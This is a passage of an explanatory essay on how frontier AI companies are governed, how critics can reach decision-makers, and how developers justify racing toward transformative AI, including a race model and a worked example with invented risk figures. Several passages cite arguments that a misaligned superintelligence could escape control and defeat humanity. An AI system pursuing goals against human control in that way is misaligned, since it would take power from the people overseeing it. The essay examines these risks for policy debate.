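# How AI developers justify building transformative AI, treat their critics and are governed

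## What it means for a developer to be insulated from criticism

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Five of them, all American-owned, are central to the public debate over how to govern AI. OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive is Sam Altman. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei runs the company, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind began in 2010 as an independent London company. Google bought it in 2014, and it now builds the Gemini models within Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also trains its own models. Elon Musk started xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023 and merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

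These companies describe their goal in different words. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Amodei prefers "powerful AI". Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, wrote to shareholders in the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026) about a plan to develop "personal superintelligence". Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could only do scientific research might be transformative without being AGI.

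An AI developer is insulated from criticism when well-founded objections do not reach, or do not influence, anyone who can change what it does. Several people who run AI companies have warned that the technology could end in catastrophe. If they are right, how a company responds when told it is making a mistake matters a great deal.

### What boards do, and for whom

A company's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the main risks. It leaves daily work to the executives. Shareholders elect the directors, in the simplest case with one vote per share.

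Directors of an ordinary company in the United States owe two main duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own. A director may still vote against a product because it endangers the public, since harm to the public tends to harm the company too. But members of the public cannot sue her for breach of duty if she votes for it. Judges also leave honest and informed decisions alone, even bad ones, under the business judgment rule.

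A charity has no shareholders, but its directors must serve its stated purpose, and the state's attorney general can normally take them to court if they abandon it. Like an ordinary company, a public benefit corporation seeks profit and has shareholders who elect the board, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' returns. In Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce that duty. The form therefore gives directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but outsiders have very little power to make them do so.

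Founders can also combine these forms. Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints and can remove the directors of a for-profit company, as at OpenAI today. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust that elects directors. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary listed companies whose founders hold special voting shares. They are the better starting point because their arrangement is so common among technology firms.

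### Who could dismiss the chief executive

Special voting shares let a company's founders sell most of it and still outvote all the other shareholders. The public buys shares with one vote each (or none), while the founders keep a class with ten votes each.

At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin share this power. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) put Page's share of the votes at 27.4% and Brin's at 25.3% on 6 April 2026, or 52.7% together. Neither has a majority alone, but together they can outvote all the other shareholders. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, holds well under 1% of the votes, and the board can dismiss him. If the board refused to do so, Page and Brin could replace its members, because shareholders elect every director each year and can remove any of them with or without cause. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google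 DeepMind, works under Pichai and is therefore one level further from the board.

One founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls Meta and is also its chief executive and chairman. He has about 61% of the votes, according to a letter from the Illinois State Treasurer to Meta's shareholders that ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors, published in April. He owns only about 13% of the company, according to a shareholder proposal quoted in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from the international investor network PRI. Eleven of the twelve directors Meta nominated in 2026 count as independent, and they could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then elect directors who would reappoint him.

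Some shareholders have asked Meta to end the arrangement. The board replies that it lets directors and managers "focus on the long term" and that independent directors look after everyone's interests. The proposal won 26.5% of the vote at the May 2026 meeting, according to *Meta AGM Results* in the newsletter corpgov. If Zuckerberg, the founder, voted all his shares against it, the other shareholders cast at most about 39% of the votes, and at least two thirds of those votes were for the change.

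SpaceX goes further. Its public offering closed on 15 June 2026 and raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), but reduced Musk's share of the votes by less than three percentage points. He held 85.1% beforehand, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and about 82.3% afterwards, based on the figure for a sale of that size in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Figures in the same filing imply that roughly a fifth of all the votes come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. Most of these shares will become fully his only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and founds a colony of a million people on Mars, but he can already vote them.

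Two clauses in SpaceX's charter protect Musk even if his share of the total vote falls. Holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors, and only a majority of Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk holds more than 90% of the Class B shares, so in effect only he can remove himself. Boards usually keep the formal authority to remove a chief executive even where founders hold most of the votes, as governance experts noted in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk*. At Meta that authority may have little practical effect, but the board could at least use it to force the founder to overrule them in public, an option SpaceX's directors don't have.

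Founder control makes a company's response to criticism depend on the judgment of one or two people. This doesn't prove that a founder will use the power badly. A founder whom nobody can dismiss can delay a profitable model on safety grounds even if investors complain, which a hired chief executive may not dare to do.

### Where a critic can go

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous will normally tell a manager first. This is the quickest route and probably settles most disagreements, though the manager may have set the model's deadline. Many companies also have an internal hotline where employees can complain in confidence. American law has required listed companies to have such a channel for accounting complaints since 2002. Companies differ in whether employees can use the hotline to complain about a model's behaviour, and in whether the people who answer would understand the complaint.

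The board is above both of these, but criticism often has to pass through management to reach it. Alphabet, for example, gives shareholders a postal and an email address for its directors and says it will generally forward messages that raise genuine concerns. The messages go to the corporate secretary, Kent Walker, who is also the company's chief legal officer, so a complaint about Alphabet's executives goes first to one of them. There is no sign that his office withholds any messages.

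A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but only under the laws it enforces. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, and the law protects only some whistleblowers from retaliation. Journalists can inform the public but cannot compel a company to do anything; their stories change its course when customers, legislators or its own staff react to them. Outside evaluators, which are organisations that test a developer's models, depend on the developer for access and often for permission to publish. An embedded evaluator examines the models and the company's practices from inside, which gives a better view but not necessarily any power to act on it.

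Courts can order a company to stop if the critic has a right to sue, but a company can narrow that right considerably, as SpaceX has done. A shareholder who believes that directors have harmed the company can ordinarily sue them on its behalf. At SpaceX, such a suit needs the backing of 3% of the shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price of $135. A court will then presume that the directors acted in good faith and on proper information. The shareholder must overcome that presumption and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, so proving carelessness is not enough.

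SpaceX has also made it harder to put a question to a shareholders' meeting. A proposer must have held at least $1 million of shares, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so none of them can meet the second requirement without soliciting him. SpaceX told investors that its rules on lawsuits would make the application of Texas law more consistent, and conceded that they might discourage suits against directors or make them more expensive.

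Resignation is the last route, and the only one that nobody can close. It shows that the critic is serious, but it also ends their access to information and may cost them money. Technology workers receive much of their pay as company shares, and some employers have written contracts that put even vested equity, the part already earned, at risk. A non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise the company, can still apply after the employee leaves.

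### Four conditions

A critic can use any of these routes and still achieve nothing. For a criticism to have effect, four things have to be true:

1. The critic has the information that the objection rests on.
2. The critic can speak without ruin, whether financial, professional or legal.
3. The objection reaches someone with the power to act on it.
4. That person is independent of the people whom the objection concerns.

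An invented case shows why the failure of one condition is enough to insulate a developer from criticism. A company plans to release a model in nine days. Its safety framework (a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards) requires the model to refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent, but the model sometimes helps when asked in Portuguese. Ines, who tests models there, might never learn this, because another team keeps the results for each language and she sees only the overall result. She might see the Portuguese results but keep quiet because the company can cancel her shares, which are worth more than her house. She might not fear that and write to the hotline, whose staff can record a complaint but cannot delay a release. Or her complaint might reach the head of product, who can delay the release but who approved the original test and promised investors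 the date, and he decides that the Portuguese results are noise. In each version the other three conditions hold, and the company still releases the faulty model.

The requirement of independence is the most open to dispute. People sometimes correct their own mistakes when a colleague points them out, and the head of product might have done so. But he would be judging his own work with a strong reason to find it sound, and nobody else could tell whether he had judged it fairly.

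Founder control affects whether a complaint can reach someone with both power and independence. A complaint about Pichai's decisions can reach Page and Brin, who did not make those decisions and have the power to overrule him. Musk at SpaceX and Zuckerberg at Meta have the final say themselves, so a critic of their decisions has to persuade them or take the complaint to a regulator, a court or the public.

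### Rejection is not insulation

Now suppose that Ines's complaint reaches a committee that can delay the release and had no part in preparing it. The committee has a second team repeat the test, and the team finds that her translation software had garbled the model's refusals so that they looked like help. The release goes ahead on schedule. The company was still not insulated from Ines's criticism, because somebody with the power to act and no stake in the answer examined her evidence.

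A shareholder proposal can fail even without the founder's votes against it. At the Meta meeting that left the founder's special shares in place, a proposal for a report on the oversight of AI data use won 10.2% of the vote, by corpgov's count. The founder's votes probably didn't change the outcome, since support that low suggests that most other shareholders also opposed the proposal or were indifferent to it. Meta had replied that its board already oversaw the matter and that existing disclosures covered it. Shareholders may have been wrong to accept that answer, but they had the chance to reject it.

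Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some secrets. A developer that publishes the details of a flaw in its safeguards may teach people how to exploit it, and an employee who gives a stranger a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) has done something worse than criticise the company. A developer can forbid both without silencing anyone who raises a concern through a proper channel. But when a company declines to comment, outsiders cannot tell whether it has a sound reply that it cannot publish or no reply at all. Only someone who is allowed to see the confidential material, and whom the company cannot punish for an unwelcome conclusion, is in a position to judge.

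## 2010 to 2025: The reasons developers give for building transformative AI

A company that says its product could cause a catastrophe has to explain why it keeps building it. Since 2010, AI developers have built up a shared explanation in charters, essays and open letters. They argue that AI will bring great benefits and that someone will build it whatever any one company does, so it is better for careful people to lead. In their view, those people can study the dangers and influence policy only if they have the most capable models, and they should release the models gradually so that society can adapt. Developers also argue that democracies should stay ahead of China. These arguments depend on one another, because great benefits alone don't justify hurrying, and the claim that someone will build AI anyway justifies joining in only if doing so improves the result.

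### Great benefits

When Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, they planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Later founders described the benefits in more detail. Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 partly to correct the impression that he was a pessimist. He thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad powerful AI could be. His central prediction, quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei's Vision*, is that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear but thought the change would feel manageable to people living through it.

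Zuckerberg gave a different reason in Meta's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. He proposed giving everyone a personal superintelligence to use for their own goals, and contrasted this with rivals who would direct it centrally towards automating work.

The argument for building advanced AI is that it would do enormous good and that this good is worth the risk. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle when to build it. During a delay, people would die of diseases that AI might have cured, but a rough calculation suggests that a small reduction in the risk of human extinction would outweigh those deaths. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI would end all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance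 of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible, or that a year of extra safety work would achieve nothing, can still reject that case.

It is also unclear whether the benefits require superintelligence. DeepMind's AlphaFold already speeds up biology, though it does little besides predict the shapes of proteins. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a short statement proposing a ban on developing superintelligence, but not on narrower systems like AlphaFold. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Steve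 Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

None of the five companies' chief executives signed the statement, but OpenAI's published position overlaps with it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called for public consultation on major decisions and public standards for when to stop training a model. Altman's 2025 essay suggested solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want, before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Unlike the signatories, who want development to wait for proof of safety, Altman expects developers to find that proof as they build.

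Even a safe system might not benefit everyone. Altman conceded in a February 2025 essay that technology doesn't by itself increase equality, and raised the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). A commenter on a LessWrong copy of Amodei's essay raised a different problem with his forecast, which is that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei partly answers this in his tenth footnote, where he says he expects AI to help build better AI but thinks the extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If he is wrong about that, the period his essay describes may be very short.

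### Someone will build it anyway

Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, and he started xAI the same year. He explained in 2025 that AI was coming with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the transition "turbulent and inevitable", though that September he asked the industry to slow it down.

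Developers argue that abstaining from building transformative AI does no good, because the technology will arrive whatever one company does, and a company that abstains changes only its own influence.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Even if a technology is certain to arrive eventually, its date and the precautions around it can still depend on who works on it. It is easy to confuse whether AGI will arrive with when and how it will. OpenAI argued in 2023 that society could not and should not stop AGI "forever", but a critic who wants a five-year pause can agree with that. A forecast that AGI is inevitable also becomes partly self-fulfilling if each developer cites the others as its reason to continue.

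Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, made the best-known case against this fatalism in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She pointed to technologies that people have held back despite their apparent value, such as human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos and geoengineering. She also questioned whether AI is an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side prefers to build weapons whatever the other does. But a developer who thinks the winner will probably lose control of its AI and die along with everyone else has little reason to race, because winning is barely better than losing.

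Anthropic answered in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for what it expected. That is reasonable for an outside observer but less convincing from a company whose own decisions affect the pace. The developers' better reply is that Grace's examples lack AI's commercial rewards. Cloning a person earns nobody billions, whereas each improvement in AI attracts customers and investors at once. Her examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely with AI.

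### Better that careful people lead

OpenAI made the argument a commitment in its 2018 Charter, promising that its main legal and moral duty would be to humanity and that it would build safe AGI itself or help others to do so. Because it feared that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for precautions, it also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to assist it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

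The clause follows from the argument that careful people should lead, since that argument doesn't depend on which careful people do. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival qualified, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI omitted the promise from a new set of principles in April 2026, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* described, although the Charter was still on its website that June. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* found that the new principles emphasized economic benefits more than the Charter did.

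Anthropic has called its own position a "calculated bet", in a passage that kouteiheika, a forum commenter, quoted. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming regardless.
2. The chance of catastrophe depends on how careful the leading developer is.
3. We are more careful than whoever would lead in our place.
4. Therefore we should try to lead.

The conclusion also requires that trying to lead doesn't add more risk than it removes. An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careless company leads and 6% if a careful one does. If the careful company enters the race, it has a 30% chance of being ahead when it matters, so its entry removes 30% of four percentage points, or 1.2 points.

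The careful company reduces risk only if it wins, but its entry also brings more money, talent and competition into the field. This speeds everyone up and leaves less time for safety work, whoever wins. If this adds one percentage point of risk, the total falls from 10% to 9.8%, and the entry was just worthwhile. If it adds two points, the total rises to 10.8%.

A second careful company now makes the same calculation and also has a 30% chance of leading. Of those 30 percentage points, 9 come from the first careful company, which doesn't reduce the risk, and 21 come from the careless one. The second company's entry therefore removes 0.84 points of risk but adds one, raising the total to 9.96%. A second entrant can thus increase the risk even when its numbers are the same as those that justified the first. Its founders will see this only if they accept that the first company was careful. OpenAI's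 founders distrusted Google, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI.

Anthropic argues that if it shows safety research also makes models more useful, rivals may invest in safety too, and a careful company then lowers risk even if it loses the race. The software researcher Andy Matuschak doubted that this was enough. In his notes on Anthropic's *Core views*, he complained that the document never discussed the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom gain from going faster, or why other developers would take notice of the company's safety work.

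There is some evidence that Anthropic has shown restraint. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by its own account chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began deploying Claude once the gap with the best public systems had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first with a product that turned out to be very valuable. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common tests, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of staying just behind the frontier.

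### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a short mathematical model of how careful competing teams would choose to be. All three worked at or with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford.

Each of *n* teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

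Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning and would now win with a slightly more dangerous project. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

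Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own skill or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
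| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding teams usually raises the risk, and reducing enmity between them always lowers it. Risk also falls when skill matters more, because a team then gains little by cutting corners. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams have no information about progress in the race, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This doesn't settle the case against openness, because the model leaves out regulators and critics who could use the information, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

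The model poses a problem for the claim that careful people should lead. All its teams start with the same values, and competition alone makes them reckless. If one of five teams insists on total safety while the other four stay at the equilibrium in the table's second row, it wins about once in 16,000 races. Real developers are less tightly constrained because customers pay for reliability, a lead can last for months, and no single finishing line ends the race. But a careful company that wants to win still has to match some of its rivals' shortcuts, unless its skill gives it a large enough lead or it can persuade them to stop as well.

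### Safety research and influence need the newest models

Anthropic presents the need to do safety research on frontier models as a major reason for its existence. It argues that the most serious safety problems may arise only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and corrects its own answers against written principles. Anthropic also argues that if future models turn out to be dangerous, researchers will need those models to prove it. It concludes that an organisation that puts safety first must train frontier models itself, because researchers need to retrain models and examine their internal workings, which they can't do through a paid service. *The Checklist*, a plan by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman (2024), warns that a shortage of computing power or a failed training run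 could put that work at risk. OpenAI similarly attributes its best safety work to its most capable models.

Anthropic's own research weakens the argument a little. By 2023 it had made progress on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, in small language models. It also planned to study dangerous traits by training them into models too weak to do harm. So some safety research doesn't need a frontier model. The rest requires full access to one, but researchers could get that without founding a company that sells one if governments or contracts obliged developers to provide it. Anthropic could reply that nobody had arranged such access in 2021 and that it couldn't wait.

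Developers make a similar claim about influence. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that policy and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient" and that it had to be at the cutting edge. Governments do consult the people who build a technology. But Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and he has had plenty of influence since. Companies with influence also have an interest in which rules governments adopt.

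Anthropic described a "pessimistic" scenario in which it would want AI development to stop. In this scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and raise the alarm. It admitted that the situation might look reassuring until very powerful systems existed, so it promised to assume that it might be in this scenario until the evidence showed otherwise.

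Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them, and so can't choose what goals the systems end up with. They say a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and nobody would get a second attempt. In their view, the careful company in the worked example would be almost as dangerous as the careless one, so a new entrant would remove almost no risk and would still add some. They call for an international ban.

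Amodei rejects the view that catastrophe is nearly certain. In a 2026 essay that was mostly about serious risks, he described "doomerism" as often exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). He has a point that nobody has shown catastrophe to be nearly certain. But Anthropic's promise to sound the alarm has a problem even if it isn't, because an alarm works only if the warning signs come early enough and governments and rivals then act on them.

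### Gradual release

OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. It reasoned that people can't foresee how they will use a new technology and have to learn from experience, which is safer with weaker systems. The company therefore releases each model as it becomes ready instead of holding models back and then releasing a far more powerful one. It had tried a cautious version of this in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months while it looked for misuse.

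This works if the harms of each release show up before the next one, if someone can still correct them, and if the release doesn't make rivals go faster. ChatGPT's release failed the last condition, because Google's managers treated its success as an emergency and hurried out products of their own. Publishing a model's weights makes correction much harder, because nobody can recall the copies. Zuckerberg, who had long favoured open release, acknowledged this difficulty in his July 2025 letter and promised to be careful about what Meta published (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

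In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if releases came to do more harm than good, and named an unsafe race as one possible harm. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared this to an oil company that intends to keep drilling and to deal with climate change very well later. He suggested that even honest managers may be tempted to wait for a final proof that never comes, because drilling is profitable. OpenAI could have answered him by naming a measurement that would trigger the change, but its document gave only general conditions.

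The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that gradual release is what gives society time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. An invention can spread quickly while its effects take decades, because hospitals, factories and courts have to reorganise around it. They expect people to stay in control during that time, and would rather help society withstand accidents and misuse than confine the technology to a few trusted companies. If they are right, there may be no decisive moment when it matters who leads, and the developers' claim to special responsibility is much weaker.

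Developers reply that AI may speed up its own development. Anthropic pointed in 2023 to models that already helped its researchers write code, and Altman wrote in 2025 that doing a decade of research in a month would obviously change the pace. Such a speed-up would answer the claim that AI's abilities will advance slowly, but it wouldn't show that organisations such as hospitals can reorganise any faster.

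### Staying ahead of China

Amodei's 2024 essay proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of advanced chips and gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. OpenAI made a similar argument in its March 2025 submission to the White House. It warned that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking, and its requests included lighter regulation.

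Some developers argue that whoever leads in AI will gain great military and economic power, that the Chinese government would use that power worse than democracies would, and that China would overtake America if American developers slowed down. They conclude that American developers shouldn't slow down, at least not alone.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, attacked the first premise in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI, so winning the race would give power to machines rather than to America. OpenAI had written in 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead. Which fear should prevail depends on how likely each outcome is, and the China argument includes no estimate of either likelihood.

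The third premise is also weaker than it looks. If America has a lead, it can use part of that lead for safety without falling behind, and chip export controls can extend it. This is harder if the lead is narrow, but a rival that is close behind also has more to gain from an agreement than one that has already lost. The argument supports export controls and negotiation at least as well as it supports lighter regulation at home.

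### Whether the mission can outweigh any objection

The journalist Karen Hao first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019. In *Empire of AI* (2025), she compares the leading developers to colonial empires, which took land and labour and justified it as progress for everyone. She argues that AI companies take the work of writers and artists without consent and rely on badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya to sort disturbing material. In her account, OpenAI's mission attracts talented people, helps its leaders raise money and brush aside regulation and dissent, and is vague enough for them to reinterpret as they need. OpenAI didn't cooperate with the book. It partly addresses her criticism in its Charter, where it said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest.

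Simple arithmetic, again with invented numbers, shows the logic of Hao's claim. Suppose a leader values a good future with AGI at a trillion points. She would then value anything that raises its probability by one in a million at a million points, and may feel entitled to impose almost that much harm on authors, workers or neighbours. If the stakes are "boundless" in both directions, as OpenAI described them in 2023, the same reasoning would justify even more harm.

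But by the same arithmetic, a critic who finds a one-in-a-million chance of losing that future gets a million points. Enormous stakes should therefore make leaders too quick to dismiss ordinary complaints but unusually eager to hear about danger. To discount warnings of danger too, a leader must believe that the good outcome depends on her own company winning, because then a delay for safety looks dangerous in itself. The claim that careful people must lead, more than the size of the mission, lets her treat any objection as an acceptable downside.

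Hao's claim about how leaders think would be supported if they answered specific objections by appealing to the mission without examining the evidence, or if they dropped their own conditions for stopping as those conditions came closer to being met. OpenAI has changed its mission statement six times in nine years and eventually removed the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). These changes fit Hao's point about reinterpretation, but they don't prove that the company acted differently.

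Cases where leaders accepted objections and lost money or their lead as a result, before outsiders forced them to, would count against the claim. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 and the staged release of GPT-2 are examples, but both date from a time when the companies had far less revenue to lose. Amodei's 2026 essay is weaker evidence, because a company gives up much less by inviting scrutiny than by accepting its results. In it he listed AI companies themselves among the dangers and wrote that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny", according to City AM's *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder's 'civilisational threat' essay?*.

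A fairer test would compare how leaders respond to two equally well-supported objections, one that would delay a release and one that would speed it up. Leaders who demand much more proof of the first are protecting their schedule, whatever they believe about their mission. Outsiders can rarely run this test because it requires the internal messages and board papers in which leaders explain their decisions.

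## 2014 to 2023: The first special governance structures and the removal of Sam Altman

DeepMind and OpenAI both tried to limit their own freedom of action years before any government did. DeepMind's founders asked for protections when they sold their company, and OpenAI's founders put a charity in charge of theirs. Both groups wanted to keep control of very powerful AI away from people who would profit from it, but both depended on a much larger company for money and computing power.

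### DeepMind's ethics board

Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, according to 9to5Google, citing The Economist's magazine 1843. Under the agreement, Google could not unilaterally take control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

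This was a large concession from a buyer, because it gave a committee control over the most valuable thing DeepMind could ever make. But the committee's main power would begin only when AGI existed, and people still disagree about what counts as AGI. The reported terms gave it no clear say over earlier decisions, such as which systems to train and which to turn into products. Google never published a list of members. All three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be on the committee, in which case they would have been judging their own work. Neither company published any of the committee's decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever refused anything.

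DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years for more independence. They proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google answered that independence made little sense after it had invested so much. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021 and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, under Hassabis.

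Google had a fair point, since few owners would pay for a laboratory's research and then give up control of the results. Its executives also had the authority to stop a product, which an outside panel might have lacked, but they were not independent because they worked for the company whose products they would review. The founders had little bargaining power because they had already sold the company, and they could do little more than threaten to resign.

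### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no owners. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit company under the charity's control and capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the charity.

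An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion. A return of $600 million would fall below that cap, so she would keep all of it. If her stake returned $5 billion, the charity would receive the $4 billion above the cap.

To reach the cap in ten years, her investment would have to grow by 58% every year. Until it did, she had the same reasons as any other investor to want fast growth. A delay for safety testing that cut her return from 60 times her stake to 50 times would cost her $100 million with or without a cap. The cap did address the outcome that OpenAI's founders worried about most, in which a few shareholders keep almost unlimited profits from AGI.

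Investors could also influence OpenAI without a vote. When Altman sought money from Microsoft, Bill Gates was unimpressed by systems that played games or solved a Rubik's cube. He wanted one that could read books and answer questions about them, so OpenAI's researchers trained a larger language model partly to win him over. This account comes from Karen Hao's book, as retold in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026). Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Some of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had told them it would.

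The charity's board had strong powers on paper:

- It controlled the for-profit company and could dismiss the chief executive.
- Its members chose their own successors, so no shareholder could replace them.
- A majority could remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
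- It would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. The directors therefore had far more formal independence than those of Alphabet or Meta, whose founders can replace them. They also had a duty to the mission in OpenAI's Charter rather than to investors. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified in 2026 that this structure had made her "cautiously optimistic" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

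### What the directors knew

Three directors left during 2023, and the others could not agree on replacements. Six remained: Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chairman), the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora) and Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University. The departures reduced the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman from five to four, which was exactly the number of directors other than him and Brockman.

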